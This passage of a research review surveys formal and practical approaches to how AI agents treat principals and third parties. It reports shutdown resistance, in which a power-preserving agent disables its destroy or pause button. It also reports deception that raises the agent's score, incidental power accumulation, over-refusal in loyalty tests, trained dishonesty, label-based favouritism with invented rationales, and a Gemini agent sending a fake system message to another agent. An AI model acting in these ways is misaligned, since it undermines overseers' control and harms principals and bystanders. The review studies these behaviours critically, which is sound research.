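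The two measures also differ in less contrived cases. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each and no useless switches or miswired buttons. They ranked the states by empowerment and by a quantity that rises with individual power, and the average rank correlation was only 0.58.

Axioms determine most of the formula for power. Some standard axioms, such as the one that the labels of goals don't matter, require a sum of some function of the capabilities. Under delay invariance, the ranking of situations stays the same if all goals become equally more remote, so this function must be *C* raised to a constant exponent. The logarithm follows from composition additivity, under which power in two unrelated parts of life adds up. For example, someone who can choose among four breakfasts and, separately, between two radio stations has 2 + 1 = 3 bits. The axioms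 for capability itself allow more possible formulas, and Heitzig and Potham chose the discounted probability as the simplest one that fits.

The axiom that makes ζ greater than 1 is more contentious. It says that moving capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power. This seems right when comparing a choice between two certain outcomes, which gives 1 bit, with a choice between two coin tosses over four different outcomes, which gives 0. But suppose someone has a 50 percent chance of getting to a hospital if she needs one and a 50 percent chance of getting to a cinema, which gives her a power of −1 bit. If an agent changes the bus routes so that her chances become 10 percent for the hospital and 90 percent for the cinema, her power rises to −0.29 bits. The axioms allow this because they treat all goals alike.

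### Protecting someone's last choice

The next formula combines the power of everyone at one moment:

$$P(s) = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h(s)}.$$

The inequality parameter ξ is above 0. With ξ = 1, two people who have 1 bit each give a sum of 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, so *P* = 0. If one has 0 bits and the other has 2, the total number of bits is the same, but the sum is 1 + 1/4 and *P* is about −0.32. Raising the second person to 10 bits, or 1,024 guaranteed options, only brings *P* to about −0.001. No finite gain brings it back to 0, because the first person's term is already 1. Under this objective, one other person's gain therefore can't justify taking away someone's last choice between two options.

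One axiom, inequality aversion, requires that moving power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one raise *P*. Designers can instead assume that some losses are too large for an equally powerful person's gains to offset. Either axiom, together with delay invariance and the requirement that adding an all-powerful person changes nothing, leads to the term $-2^{-\xi I}$. Additivity for a single person then gives the logarithm.

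At ξ = 1, a person's last bit is protected against gains to only one other person. If three people have 1 bit each, *P* is −0.58. If one falls to 0 and the other two rise to 3 bits each, *P* rises to −0.32, so the agent would make the trade. Heitzig and Potham prove that gains to *k* others, each starting with 1 bit, cannot outweigh the loss of a person's last bit when $k \le 2^{\xi}-1$. In a town of a million people, this protection requires ξ to be about 20. At that value, taking even a tenth of a bit from someone with 1 bit outweighs unlimited gains for three others who also have 1 bit, so the agent could hardly do anything that has both winners and losers. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that this much inequality aversion may look extreme, and defend it by appealing to minimal individual rights.

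The formula also has the awkward consequence that adding any person with finite power lowers the score, however much power she has. For example, one person with 3 bits gives *P* = 3, but two people with 3 bits each give *P* = 2. The paper predicts problems of population ethics in very large settings, but this one already arises with two people.

### Power over time

The agent also has to consider what happens later, and it can't be certain about it. Its long-term objective is

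$$L(s_t) = -\log_2 \mathbb{E}\left[D^{\rho}\right], \qquad D = \sum_{k \ge 0} \frac{\gamma_r^{k}}{2^{\eta P(s_{t+k})}},$$

where *k* counts the steps from now, $\gamma_r$ is the agent's discount factor, η sets its aversion to unequal power over time and ρ its aversion to uncertainty. With η and ρ both at 1, a single moment in which one person certainly has 1 bit scores 1, while an even chance of 0 or 2 bits scores 0.68.

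The axioms allow an objective that is averse to inequality over time, indifferent to it, or in favour of it, and the same is true for uncertainty. Heitzig and Potham chose aversion to both because of the incentives it gives the agent.

Adding up power across people before adding it up over time has a drawback. Suppose two colleagues compete for a spare room every week, and whoever gets it has 1 bit of power while the other has 0. *P* is −0.58 each week either way, so the agent has no reason to let them take turns instead of always favouring the same one. An appendix to the 2026 paper describes the reverse order, which calculates each person's lifetime power first. With ξ = 2, η = 1 and ρ = 1, that version favours taking turns. The paper keeps the first order mainly for practical reasons, such as being able to compare the power of different generations.

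A second problem is that every further moment adds to the sum *D* and so lowers *L*. If a person has 3 bits of power at each moment and $\gamma_r$ = 0.99, a future of 100 moments scores −2.99. If everything ends at the second moment and leaves her with no power, the score is −0.16, so the agent would prefer the early ending. A designer can prevent this by modelling a bad ending as a state that lasts. If the first moment is followed by 99 moments at 0 bits, the score is −5.97, which is worse than −2.99. Heitzig and Potham model the ending this way in their example about shutting an agent down, but the formula doesn't require it.

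Finally, the agent chooses among its actions at random, with probabilities

$$\pi_r(a \mid s) \propto 2^{\beta_r Q_r(s,a)}, \qquad Q_r(s,a) = -\log_2 \mathbb{E}\left[2^{-L(s')}\right].$$

With $\beta_r$ = 5, an action that scores one bit better is 32 times as likely. The agent doesn't always take the best-scoring action because the measure almost certainly omits something important about power, and an agent that maximised it fully could drive the omitted part to an extreme. But choosing partly at random also leaves a small chance of a disastrous action. Heitzig and Potham (2025) discuss an agent that has some probability of flipping a switch that would destroy the world. They suggest that an agent should plan as if it were more error-prone than it is.

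### Short menus, one confirmation and labelled buttons

An agent that maximised empowerment would offer people as many options as possible. Under this objective, more options help only as long as people can still find the one they want. The best number is approximately

$$k \approx \frac{e^{\beta_h}-1}{\zeta-1},$$

where $\beta_h$ is the person's rationality parameter. If it is 2, she is about 7.4 times as likely to pick the option she wants as any particular wrong one. With ζ also at 2, the formula gives about six options.

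| Options offered | Chance that she gets what she wants | Her power in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 0.63 |
| 6 | 60% | 1.09 |
| 20 | 28% | 0.65 |

With the best menu, she therefore ends up with the wrong thing four times in ten. Many people would prefer a shorter menu, at least for decisions they can't reverse, and a designer could shorten it by raising ζ.

The agent also asks for confirmation, since people sometimes give the wrong order. Suppose a person makes a mistake 10 percent of the time and her discount factor is 0.99. If the agent obeys at once, her capability for the task she wants is 0.89. If it asks for one confirmation, and starts again when the two answers differ, her capability is 0.964. A second confirmation reduces it to 0.958, because the extra delay lowers her capability more than preventing further errors raises it, so the agent asks only once. The 2026 paper reports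 this as *k* = 2 because *k* includes the original order. The 2025 paper reported *k* = 3, or two confirmations, because its formula left out the delay in the final, successful round.

An agent like this would consult Matt Robb for a different reason than the considerate agents described earlier. It has no estimate of what he wants, so it can't substitute a prediction for his answer. However, Heitzig and Potham also suggest a compromise in which the agent gradually learns people's actual goals and gives those goals more weight. That would make the agent more useful, but, like the earlier agents, it could then rely on a confident prediction instead of asking him.

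In the confirmation example, the agent commits in advance to carrying out a confirmed order. A proof in the paper shows why it would make such commitments if it could. Suppose an agent can do task A or task B, and a person has two buttons. If the agent labels the buttons and commits to following the labels, a rational person has 1 bit of power. If it does A whatever she presses, she has 0 bits. If it plans to respond to the buttons but doesn't tell her how, she has to guess, and her power is −1 bit, which is worse than having no choice.

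For similar reasons, the agent would tend to follow social norms. If people expect others to drive on the right, an agent that drives on the left causes collisions, and people can do less after a collision. This is a hypothesis without a general proof. It covers only norms that help people reach their goals, so the agent might ignore a rule of politeness that doesn't affect anyone's options.

The agent usually divides a resource equally between two people, unless the resource is useful only in bulk. Suppose a person's power in bits is the square of her share. An equal split gives each person 0.25 bits, and at ξ = 1 the agent gives everything to one of them instead. At ξ = 4, where inequality aversion is stronger, it splits the resource equally.

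### Resisting shutdown, misleading people and gaining power

Heitzig and Potham also derive behaviour that people may not want. If an agent has a pause button and a destroy button, it will usually leave the pause button working and disable the destroy button, because destroying the agent would permanently end the help it gives, while pausing it would only interrupt that help.

The 2025 paper works through a case in which a person can reach the equivalent of 100 goals with the agent's help. If the agent expects her to press each button with a probability of 1 percent per step, it disables the destroy button even if she could reach almost as many goals without the agent. If the probability that she destroys the agent is 0.1 percent, it leaves that button working only if she could reach at least 92 goals alone. In the 2026 version, where she can reach 90 goals alone and 100 with help, the agent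 also disables the pause button if it expects her to press it in more than about one step in eleven.

Such an agent may well make people dependent on it as it keeps extending what they can do, and the more they depend on it, the stronger its reason to stop them from switching it off. The papers list willingness to accept correction among the objective's benefits, but that covers only orders and pauses, and a developer who discovers that an agent has a faulty model of people may need to remove it for good. As a partial remedy, which they haven't tested, Heitzig and Potham suggest making the agent assume that it might break down, or start to minimise people's power, at some small rate. It would then have a reason not to make people rely on it too much.

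The agent may also mislead people about what others will do. In an example from the 2025 paper, two people each decide whether to insist or give way. If both insist, each has a 1/6 chance of reaching their goal. If only one insists, that person is certain to succeed and the other has a 1/3 chance. If both give way, each has a 3/4 chance. Someone who expects the other to insist does better by giving way, so the agent can get both to give way by falsely telling each that the other will insist. With ζ = 2 and ξ = 1, *P* is −1.83 after the lie, compared with −3.32 when both have correct beliefs and one insists. The paper suggests that the higher total might justify the deception. However, the example ends after one round, before the two people can discover the lie and stop believing the agent. Adding a penalty for false beliefs to the objective might discourage such lies.

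The agent's own power can grow as a by-product. Heitzig and Potham imagine a row of boxes full of switches, most with labels that only the agent can read. The agent opens a box, gives a person the switches she can use and moves on to the next box. It keeps the other switches because handing them over would take time and wouldn't help her, so it ends up controlling more of the world than she does. If a box opens only after someone has flipped the leftover switches in the previous one, the agent will flip them too. Heitzig and Potham consider it debatable whether the agent's added power is a problem as long as people also gain power. It looks more serious if someone else could later take over the agent or change its objective.

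Because the agent values people's future power, it will also withhold things they could use to disable themselves. In one example, a person can reach 100 goals, and the agent could give her a pill that causes a permanent coma. With $\gamma_r$ = 0.99, the agent gives her the pill only if the probability that she takes it at any step is below roughly one in a million.

### Who writes the list of goals

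All of these results depend on the list of goals, because merging or splitting goals changes people's measured power. Suppose the list contains "have breakfast" as one goal and 16 ways to arrange the living-room cushions as separate goals. An agent that guarantees a person any cushion arrangement they choose scores 4 bits, while one that guarantees them breakfast scores 0. The useless switches that misled an empowerment-maximising robot would also mislead this one if each pattern of switches were on the list.

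Heitzig and Potham hope to draw general human goals from language models instead of collecting data about individuals. This would probably produce a sensible list for common situations, but it would favour the goals that people write about most. Their alternative is to make every state of the world a goal. This would require no list, but it would give a preference about each particle of dust as much weight as one about who comes to the door.

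Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, who include Heitzig, write that a robot maximising this kind of power can exploit the choice of goals, and they leave the fix to a companion manuscript. They don't claim that the measure is a safe objective on its own. An online post, *a few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, makes the general point that a formal measure of power may be useful for tracking what is happening to people even if it isn't a suitable target for an agent.

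Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose a way to do such tracking from records of real use. It compares how often people reach the goal they are pursuing with how often they would reach a goal on the list by chance. For example, if there are four possible goals, and people reach the one they want 90 percent of the time and otherwise reach none, then outcomes carry at least 1.5 of a possible 2 bits of information about what people wanted. Someone still has to label each record with the person's goal. They also advise against training an agent on this number, since that would corrupt the measurement.

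The agent's model of human behaviour matters just as much. Suppose the agent overestimates the rationality of the person choosing from the menu, setting her rationality parameter at 3 when it is 2. It will offer her about 19 options instead of six, and her chance of getting what she wants will fall from 60 to 29 percent, yet the agent will calculate that her power has increased. Heitzig and Potham warn of this kind of "wishful thinking", in which training produces a convenient but inaccurate model of people, and call for independent attempts to make the approach fail.

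### One robot, one person and a key

The only experiment in the two papers is small. In 2025, Heitzig and Potham put a simulated robot and a simulated person in a gridworld with a locked door that the person couldn't open. The robot didn't know that she wanted to reach a square on the other side, and every open square counted as a possible goal. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of her way.

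This shows that an agent can learn a useful sequence of actions from the objective without knowing the person's goal. Franzmeyer and colleagues had already obtained similar behaviour with simpler measures of choice, and the experiment didn't compare the new measure with any of those. The gridworld also had only one person, so the experiment couldn't test how the agent trades one person's power against another's, which is the main addition to earlier work.

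The companion paper promised in the August 2026 paper, on estimating the measures at scale and testing them, does not appear to have come out by early December. Disempower-Grid would be an easy place to start because it already has a bystander and a measure of what the bystander loses.

A personal agent would probably need a different version of this objective, because an agent that gave priority to the least powerful people it could reach would spend little time on its principal's tasks, such as selling keyboards. Heitzig and Potham mention using power as a limit instead of a goal. The agent would serve its principal, but only through actions that it doesn't expect to reduce people's combined power below the present level in the long run. Because the limit applies to combined power, the agent could still disadvantage one bystander if it increased someone else's power enough to compensate.

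## What language-model agents are told about third parties, and what they do

In the formal proposals, a designer protects other people by adding a term to the agent's reward. The agents in actual use run on language models. Their developers describe in ordinary prose how a model should treat third parties, then train it towards that description. Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, both publish their descriptions.

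### Anthropic's contractor

Under *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), Claude acts for its principals: Anthropic, the operators who build products on Claude, and the users of those products. Claude should give weight to their instructions. Third parties' instructions don't have this standing, but Claude should still weigh their interests. When a principal's wishes conflict with a third party's wellbeing, Claude should act like a contractor who builds what the client wants but won't break the safety codes that protect others.

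The same sentence also sets a different standard, that Claude should act in the way that is "most beneficial". A contractor who follows the building code may still block a neighbour's light without having to consider whether the client's extension is worth it, but an agent looking for the most beneficial action would have to consider that. The rest of the constitution is closer to this standard, because its absolute prohibitions cover only extreme cases, such as helping to build weapons of mass destruction or attack a power grid. For everyday harm to outsiders, Claude has to consider how likely, severe, reversible and widespread the harm is, whether the people affected consented to it, and how vulnerable they are.

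Two other factors on the list are Claude's counterfactual impact and whether Claude is the proximate cause of the harm. These can conflict. If a robot uses milk that a guest would otherwise have drunk, the housemate goes without either way, but the robot is the direct cause of her loss. The constitution leaves Claude to decide which factor matters more.

Anthropic also holds Claude to a higher standard for actions nobody told it to take. Askell and Carlsmith consider a financial adviser who moves a client's money into bad investments unprompted more culpable than one who does so on the client's instructions. This matters for agents because a short instruction leaves most of the details open. Someone who tells an agent to sell a keyboard hasn't specified the messages, the pickup time or what to do if a buyer arrives early. Much of how the agent treats the buyer is therefore its own choice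 and falls under the higher standard. But Anthropic doesn't want Claude to check in more than necessary on simple tasks, and doesn't regard an unhelpful response as automatically safe.

The strongest protection for outsiders is the honesty rule. Claude should basically never lie to or actively deceive anyone it interacts with, even with white lies. Anthropic wants honesty to work almost like one of the absolute constraints, though it isn't one. Muse told a waiting buyer that the seller was at home without knowing whether he was. An agent that did this would break the rule even if the message did the buyer no harm.

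### OpenAI's rule on side effects

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) allows a model to pursue only goals that follow from instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, in descending order of authority. The model must not act as an enforcer of laws or morality. Apart from prohibiting serious harm, the spec protects other people's interests mainly through a side-effects rule that developers and users cannot override. An agent should keep side effects small, especially irreversible ones, and favour approaches that least disrupt the user and non-users. Side effects include spending money, sending emails, deleting files and widening access to data.

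This guidance resembles the side-effect penalties of 2018 to 2020 more than a caring coefficient, because it limits how much an agent changes without requiring an estimate of how much each change matters to the people affected. It also shares one of the penalties' weaknesses. OpenAI prefers steps that the assistant can easily reverse, but such steps can still harm others. Suppose an agent books tables at three restaurants and cancels two an hour before dinner. The agent can reverse each booking in seconds and its user loses nothing, but the two restaurants may have turned other diners away. The preference for reversible steps favours this plan, even though the preference for minimal disruption to non-users counts against it.

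OpenAI also requires the agent and its user to agree on the agent's scope, including which sub-goals it may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when it must stop to ask. The agent may not go beyond this scope even if that seems to be in the user's interest. Bystanders have no part in the agreement. OpenAI defines a "bad surprise" as a lasting negative outcome that the user might not have intended, so a cost that the user knowingly passes on to a bystander doesn't count as one.

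The narrow scope protects outsiders from uninvited interference. If a user is having trouble with a colleague, the assistant may suggest what to say, but it must never contact the colleague on its own initiative. Anthropic's approach gives a model more room to notice an unusual harm to an outsider, but also to misjudge it.

OpenAI added the rules on scope and side effects to its Model Spec in September 2025. Its *Model Release Notes* list two later updates to the Spec, on 18 December 2025 and 18 August 2026. The changes OpenAI described mostly concern teenagers, false premises and being clear about what a model can do. It didn't mention side effects, but both updates also included small edits that it didn't describe.

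Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as intended. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains the thinking behind its rules and describes them as partly a target for future behaviour. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests of how well models follow the rules.

### What an agent owes its principal

A person who negotiates for someone else has legal duties to that person. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) takes five of these duties from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an American summary of the law on acting for others: loyalty, obedience to the authority granted, confidentiality, candour and diligence. Several legal scholars want AI agents to be fiduciaries, who would have to put their principal's interests first.

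Duties to third parties have received less attention. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) cites an argument by Mark Riedl and Deven Desai that computer scientists have given too little thought to agents' loyalty and to their relations with third parties.

Loyalty and consideration for outsiders conflict less often than they might seem to. If a seller's agent talks a buyer up from $80 to $90 for a keyboard, the seller gains the $10 that the buyer loses. An agent that gave both people's money equal weight would have no reason to bargain, so a loyal agent has to favour its principal here. A wasted trip, by contrast, harms the buyer without helping the seller. The agent can keep the seller's minimum price secret and still tell the truth about whether the seller is at home. Candour, as Liu describes it, even forbids false factual claims on the principal's behalf.

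The conflict is sharper when the seller would gain from the buyer's ignorance, for instance about a broken key. In *Loyal Agents*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) hold that safety, third-party welfare and legal duties to disclose all override loyalty. However, their tests exclude cases where the law requires disclosure, such as when an immigration applicant has previously been refused a visa. They consider the boundary between strategic vagueness and deception an open question, in human negotiation as well.

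There is some evidence that training for one duty can weaken another. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, describe Anthropic's finding that training exercises in business skills and in resisting hostile agents had inadvertently contributed to dishonesty in Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the exercises for Opus 4.8 and reported that the new model was more honest, but also easier to scam and worse at negotiating.

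### Loyalty in numbers

Li and Shi built a test in which an agent uses separate channels to talk to its principal and to the counterparty in a deal. In one case, the principal is selling a car and will accept no less than $12,000. The agent fails if it reveals that figure, gives in to an ultimatum, hints that the seller is in a hurry, or writes a listing that mentions the lower price. It also fails if it refuses a harmless request from the seller, such as summarising her own notes, so an agent can't get a perfect score by refusing everything.

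Li and Shi tested thirteen models on 36 cases under three sets of instructions, and repeated the whole exercise five times. Nine models failed in at most 20 percent of runs. One failed in 46 percent, GPT-5-mini in 54 percent, GPT-5 in 71 percent and Qwen3.5-27B in 75 percent. The last three rarely leaked anything, but they refused something legitimate in 67 percent of their runs, compared with 14 percent for the nine models that failed least.

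Telling models to treat the counterparty as a hostile stranger did little to help the better-performing group overall and made the over-refusing group perform worse. Some models began to mistake their own principal for the stranger. Labeling each message with its sender reduced refusals caused by this confusion from nine in twelve cases to three.

Li and Shi tried several training methods and found that leaks and refusals usually moved in opposite directions. They concluded that the trade-off is a structural limit. Later results from Huang and colleagues suggest that at least part of it comes from the training method. On the same test, their trained model with four billion parameters leaked in 10 percent of runs and over-refused in 11 percent. Li and Shi's trained Qwen model, which is twice as large, leaked in 12 percent and over-refused in 30 percent.

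The counterparties in Li and Shi's test were language models, which may be easier to resist than a skilled human negotiator. Li also has a commercial interest in the problem because he works for Pine AI, which sells agents for disputes over bills and subscriptions, though the results were unfavorable to such agents.

Liu's benchmark replaces the improvising counterparty with a fixed program. It has 252 situations, such as refunds, medical bills and flat-sharing, and runs each one with seven tactics, including false urgency and instructions hidden in the counterparty's messages. A simulated principal sets a limit, names a range in which the agent must ask before accepting, and sometimes tightens the limit halfway through. A run counts as a faithful success only if the agent either reaches a deal within the limit or walks away when no such deal exists, and does so without breaching loyalty,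 authority or confidentiality.

Seventeen models with downloadable weights achieved this in 6 to 75 percent of runs. A simple rule-based program, written with some knowledge of how the scenarios work, did so in 92 percent. Of the 13,755 deals the models made, 48 percent involved at least one breach. The most common problem was revealing the principal's limit, which different models did in 2 to 80 percent of runs. In one case, an agent seeking a credit on an internet bill told the company that its client needed at least $145, and the company gave her exactly that.

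Since the counterparty follows fixed rules, Liu could calculate how much the speaker loses by making such a remark. When the rule-based program added one sentence revealing its limit, its share of the available gain fell from 70 percent to zero. This is a worst case, because the fixed-rule counterparty exploits a revealed limit more fully than language-model counterparties tend to. The benchmark also leaves out the leading closed models. Huang and colleagues tested two of those on short exchanges and measured how much private information, weighted by sensitivity, an opponent could reconstruct from a reply. The figure was 11 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 19 percent for GPT-5.5.

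These tests record little about how the counterparty fares. Li and Shi include cases where the agent must protect a third party's confidences, such as the names of other witnesses to an incident, but their headline rates combine failures in these cases with failures towards the principal. Liu wrote a procedure for detecting false claims to the counterparty but didn't use it in the published results. An agent could therefore invent a rival buyer, get a better price and still be scored as a faithful success.

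To check for lies, Huang and colleagues sampled 500 replies from each model before and after loyalty training. At most 3.1 percent contained false or misleading statements, and the rates were similar before and after. So training an agent to keep secrets need not make it dishonest. Anthropic's experience came from broader training that also covered business skills.

### Harm to human bystanders

None of the loyalty tests directly measures harm to human bystanders, and the closest safety tests don't seem to report it separately. A little-known test may measure it directly.

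*SEAM* (2026) tests computer-use agents on everyday hazards involving allergies, medication, pregnancy, accessibility and child safety. The agent can recognize each hazard only by combining two facts that are harmless on their own. In an invented example, one email mentions a guest's nut allergy and another has a recipe containing nuts. The person at risk could be the user or someone else, so a total that combines both cases can't show whether agents take less care with third parties.

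*VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) collects coding tasks in which agents complete the work but cause damage along the way. In one, an agent had to make sure that teammates could easily access some files, so it gave everyone on the system permission to read, change and run them, which let people outside the team tamper with the team's work. Loosened permissions appear in 23 percent of the benchmark's cases, but this figure reflects how the cases were chosen, not how often agents loosen permissions. *ATBench* (2026) covers a broader range of harms, including financial, physical and reputational ones, but its categories don't identify who suffers them.

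Liu's benchmark would be a practical starting point for a direct test. Its counterparties already have defined interests, so researchers could add a penalty for a wasted trip or a false message and report how much each agent's success harms the other side.

### No notice and no way to object

Someone who suffers such a loss also needs to find out what happened and be able to object. Shi and DiFranzo examined 46 research papers and 17 other public documents about AI agents, such as technical manuals and governance frameworks. For each, they recorded whether a reader could tell what the agent was allowed to do, what it did, who could stop it, who checked the result, how to repair a mistake and how to challenge an action.

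| What the document makes clear | Documents out of 63 |
|---|---|
| Which tools the agent acts through | 40 |
| Records of what the agent did | 37 |
| Effects on third parties | 30 |
| A check before consequential actions | 6 |
| A checker independent of the agent | 4 |
| A way to undo or repair the effects | 2 |
| A way for people to challenge an action | 1 |

Nearly half of the documents clearly acknowledged effects on third parties, but only one clearly described a way to challenge an action. That one was about contestable AI in general, not a working agent. Another 28 mentioned something relevant, such as a feedback form, but didn't explain who would review a complaint or what could result from it.

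Shi and DiFranzo give the example of an agent that changes a shared record at work. A colleague may notice the change without knowing that an agent made it, and so not know whom to ask. The operator might have a complete log, but the colleague can't see it. They argue that an affected person needs to know which action involved them, on whose authority the agent acted, which organisation is responsible and how to get a correction. Giving everyone the full log would be a poor solution because it could expose private data about the user and other people.

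Mistakes are also harder to repair outside the agent's own system. A programmer can restore an earlier version of a file, but can't unsend a message that a customer has already read. OpenAI's preference for reversible steps helps, as does its advice to document actions and how to reverse them. But those records are for users and others with the authority to monitor the agent, not for the customer.

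The counts don't show how many agents in use lack a complaints procedure. Shi and DiFranzo chose the documents by hand, one person did the main coding, and companies may have procedures they don't publish. Many of the research papers also had no reason to discuss complaints. Even so, a procedure is of little use to outsiders who can't find it. The buyer in the Muse case could at least leave a bad rating, because Marketplace already let him do so before any agent was involved.

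### How agents treat other agents

Increasingly, the other party is also an AI agent. In its constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to bring the same core values and judgement to its dealings with other AI systems as to those with people. In November 2026, Darion Cassel, Ariana Azarbal and Anna Soligo, who work at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, published *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, a study of how AI agents behave towards one another. It defines welfare regard as a disposition to consider, for another's own sake, how one's actions might benefit or harm them. Whether AI models have any welfare is an open question, so the study measures only behaviour that looks like concern.

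The researchers tested five models (Kimi K3, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) in seven settings. The table describes the four main settings.

| Role of the tested model | Situation | What counted as regard | Who showed most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | A subagent receives abusive comments on its code | Comforting it or reporting the reviewer | Claude, for comfort |
| Coworker | Another agent can't run its jobs because the queue is full | Pausing or cancelling its own jobs | Grok |
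| Peer | Another agent posts that it is stuck on a proof | Comforting it or offering help | Kimi for comfort, Gemini for help |
| Researcher | A user asks for an experiment that might distress a model | Raising concerns, refusing or adding protections | Claude |

Claude showed apparent regard 38 percent of the time on average across all seven settings, compared with 27 to 32 percent for the other four models. The ranking depends heavily on which behaviours the average includes. Claude often offered comfort but gave up resources less readily, while GPT-5.5 did the opposite. Grok almost never comforted anyone but gave up the most places in the queue, which probably helps an agent with a deadline more than a kind message would.

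The tested agent had just enough computing time to finish its task, so giving away any slot hurt the person it worked for. Whether doing so was considerate or disloyal depends on what that person would have wanted, and the agent had no instructions about this.

Claude and Gemini treated models from their own family better than others, while Grok treated other Grok models worse. When the researchers changed the models' labels, Claude's preference followed the label, and the model's actual identity made no significant difference. In a setting where agents shared a budget for resources, Claude gave resources to GPT-5.5 in 51 percent of cases when it was labeled Opus 4.8, but to Opus 4.8 in only 15 percent of cases when it was labeled GPT-5.5.

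Claude rarely gave the label as its reason. When it shared with an agent labelled as Claude, it usually wrote that this would maximise efficiency, and when it refused others, it usually wrote that it had to focus on its own task. Yet it rated the abilities of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 about equally. Such favouritism could also be unfair to people. The researchers imagine a lender whose agent gives less credit to customers represented by GPT than to those represented by Claude. The preference would have nothing to do with the customers themselves, and the lender's agent might give a respectable reason for each refusal.

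Some of Claude's other responses look more like real concern. It was much more likely to abandon its own task for a peer that expressed strong distress than for one that expressed little or none. As a monitor of conversations between agents, it could step in when one agent abused another, but the researchers told it that doing so would leave other conversations unreviewed. Claude always stepped in when fewer than three conversations would go unreviewed, and did so less often as the number rose towards 200. An agent with a fixed caring coefficient would show the same pattern, since it helps until the loss outweighs the weighted benefit. However, this result comes from only three of the six test conversations, because the number left unreviewed made no difference in the others.

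The model's role and the user's description of the task also mattered, which a fixed coefficient wouldn't explain. Across Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.5, models comforted a subagent they managed in 43 percent of cases but supported a struggling peer in only 14 percent. Models also added more protections to an experiment when the user described it as AI welfare research than when the user described the same experiment as safety research.

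Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo stress that none of this shows that concern for another agent caused the behaviour. A model might comfort a subagent because people comfort each other in the text it learned from, or because it avoids anything that resembles distress. It might share resources because its training made it generally helpful, or because it assumes all the agents share a goal. The researchers are also unsure whether more regard between agents would make AI systems easier or harder to oversee.

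An agent's motive for sharing helps predict whether it will share again, though on a single occasion it makes no difference to the agent waiting in the queue or the person that agent works for. An agent that shares because it assumes a common goal may stop once it learns that the goals conflict, and one that responds to expressions of distress may give more to whichever agent complains most convincingly. One Gemini agent in the study tried a cruder tactic when a Kimi agent wouldn't make room in the queue, sending it a fake system message saying that the simulation was over and that it should cancel its jobs. The tested agents generally recognized such messages as fake.

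## Collective outcomes when many agents pursue their own goals

An agent that gives up its place in a crowded queue hurts the person it works for, so a loyal agent keeps its place. But if every agent takes as much as it can, the people they work for may all end up with less. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) mentions a real case in which AI crawlers competing to download training data from small code-hosting websites generated so much traffic that some of the sites went down. Each crawler served its owner by downloading quickly, but once a site went down, none of them could download from it.

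### Four agents and 100 units

In a social dilemma, each party does better by putting its own interests first, whatever the others do, but all of them are worse off when everyone does this than when everyone cooperates.

Suppose four agents share 100 units of computing capacity a day, and the system divides the capacity in proportion to their requests. Each agent needs 25 units and gets 25 if they all ask for that amount. If one asks for 50 instead, the requests add up to 125, so that agent receives 50/125 of the capacity, or 40 units, and the others get 20 each. If a unit is worth 1 to a principal who needs it and 0.2 as a spare, theKagent that asked for more raises its principal's welfare from 25 to 28 and lowers each other principal's from 25 to 20. Total welfare falls from 100 to 88.

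The other three can respond by asking for 50 as well, and then each gets 25 again. Nobody has lost anything yet, but the requests no longer show who needs what, which matters once needs differ. Suppose that the four agents need 10, 20, 30 and 40 units each day, and rotate so that each agent has each level of need once every four days. Honest requests would give every principal exactly what they need, worth 100 over the four days. But an agent always gets more by asking for more, so all four ask for the maximum the system accepts, and each receives 25 units every day. Each principal's welfare over the four days is then 13 + 21 + 25 + 25 = 84.

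If all the agents went back to making honest requests, every principal would gain 16. That would be a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. No agent can achieve it alone, because an agent that asks honestly while the others exaggerate gets less.

The price of anarchy measures how much self-interested behaviour reduces total welfare. It is the highest total welfare the parties could achieve, divided by the total in the worst equilibrium. An equilibrium is an outcome that no party can improve for itself by changing only its own behaviour. Here the price of anarchy is 100/84, or about 1.19. A value of 1 would mean that self-interest does not reduce total welfare.

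### When self-interest helps everyone

Agents that care only about their own principals can also make everyone better off, most obviously by trading. Suppose Ann's agent and Bob's agent each have to review a contract and build a spreadsheet. Ann's agent needs one hour for a contract and two for a spreadsheet, while Bob's needs six and three. Working alone, Ann's agent takes three hours and Bob's takes nine. If Ann's agent reviews both contracts and Bob's builds both spreadsheets, Ann's takes two hours and Bob's takes six. Both principals gain because each agent specialises in what it does relatively well, even though Ann's agent is faster at both jobs.

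Either side can refuse a trade, so a trade normally happens only if both expect to gain. In the shared pool, by contrast, an agent can take units from the others without asking them. But the right to refuse a trade protects only the parties to it, and only if they know what they are agreeing to.

Competition between self-interested agents can also benefit others. Two sellers who keep undercutting each other are in a social dilemma, since both would earn more if they kept their prices high. Their customers pay less because the sellers fail to cooperate.

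### Lakes, batteries and crowds

Researchers have tested language-model agents in many social dilemmas. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known early test, GovSim, which has versions for three shared resources. In the fishing version, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately, see what everyone took and then talk. The remaining fish double, up to the lake's limit, but the stock collapses permanently if it falls below 5 tons. Each agent can therefore take 10 tons a month indefinitely, or 120 tons in a year. If they empty the lake in the first month, each gets 20 tons in total.

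Most of the 15 models Piatti and colleagues tested used up the shared resource almost at once. The best, GPT-4o, made it last all 12 months in 53.3 percent of runs, followed by Claude 3 Opus at 46.7 percent. When a selfish newcomer joined a group of GPT-4o agents, that rate fell to 33.3 percent and the average agent's total catch fell by almost half. Talking to each other helped agents preserve the resource; without it, the more successful models overused the resource by 22 percent.

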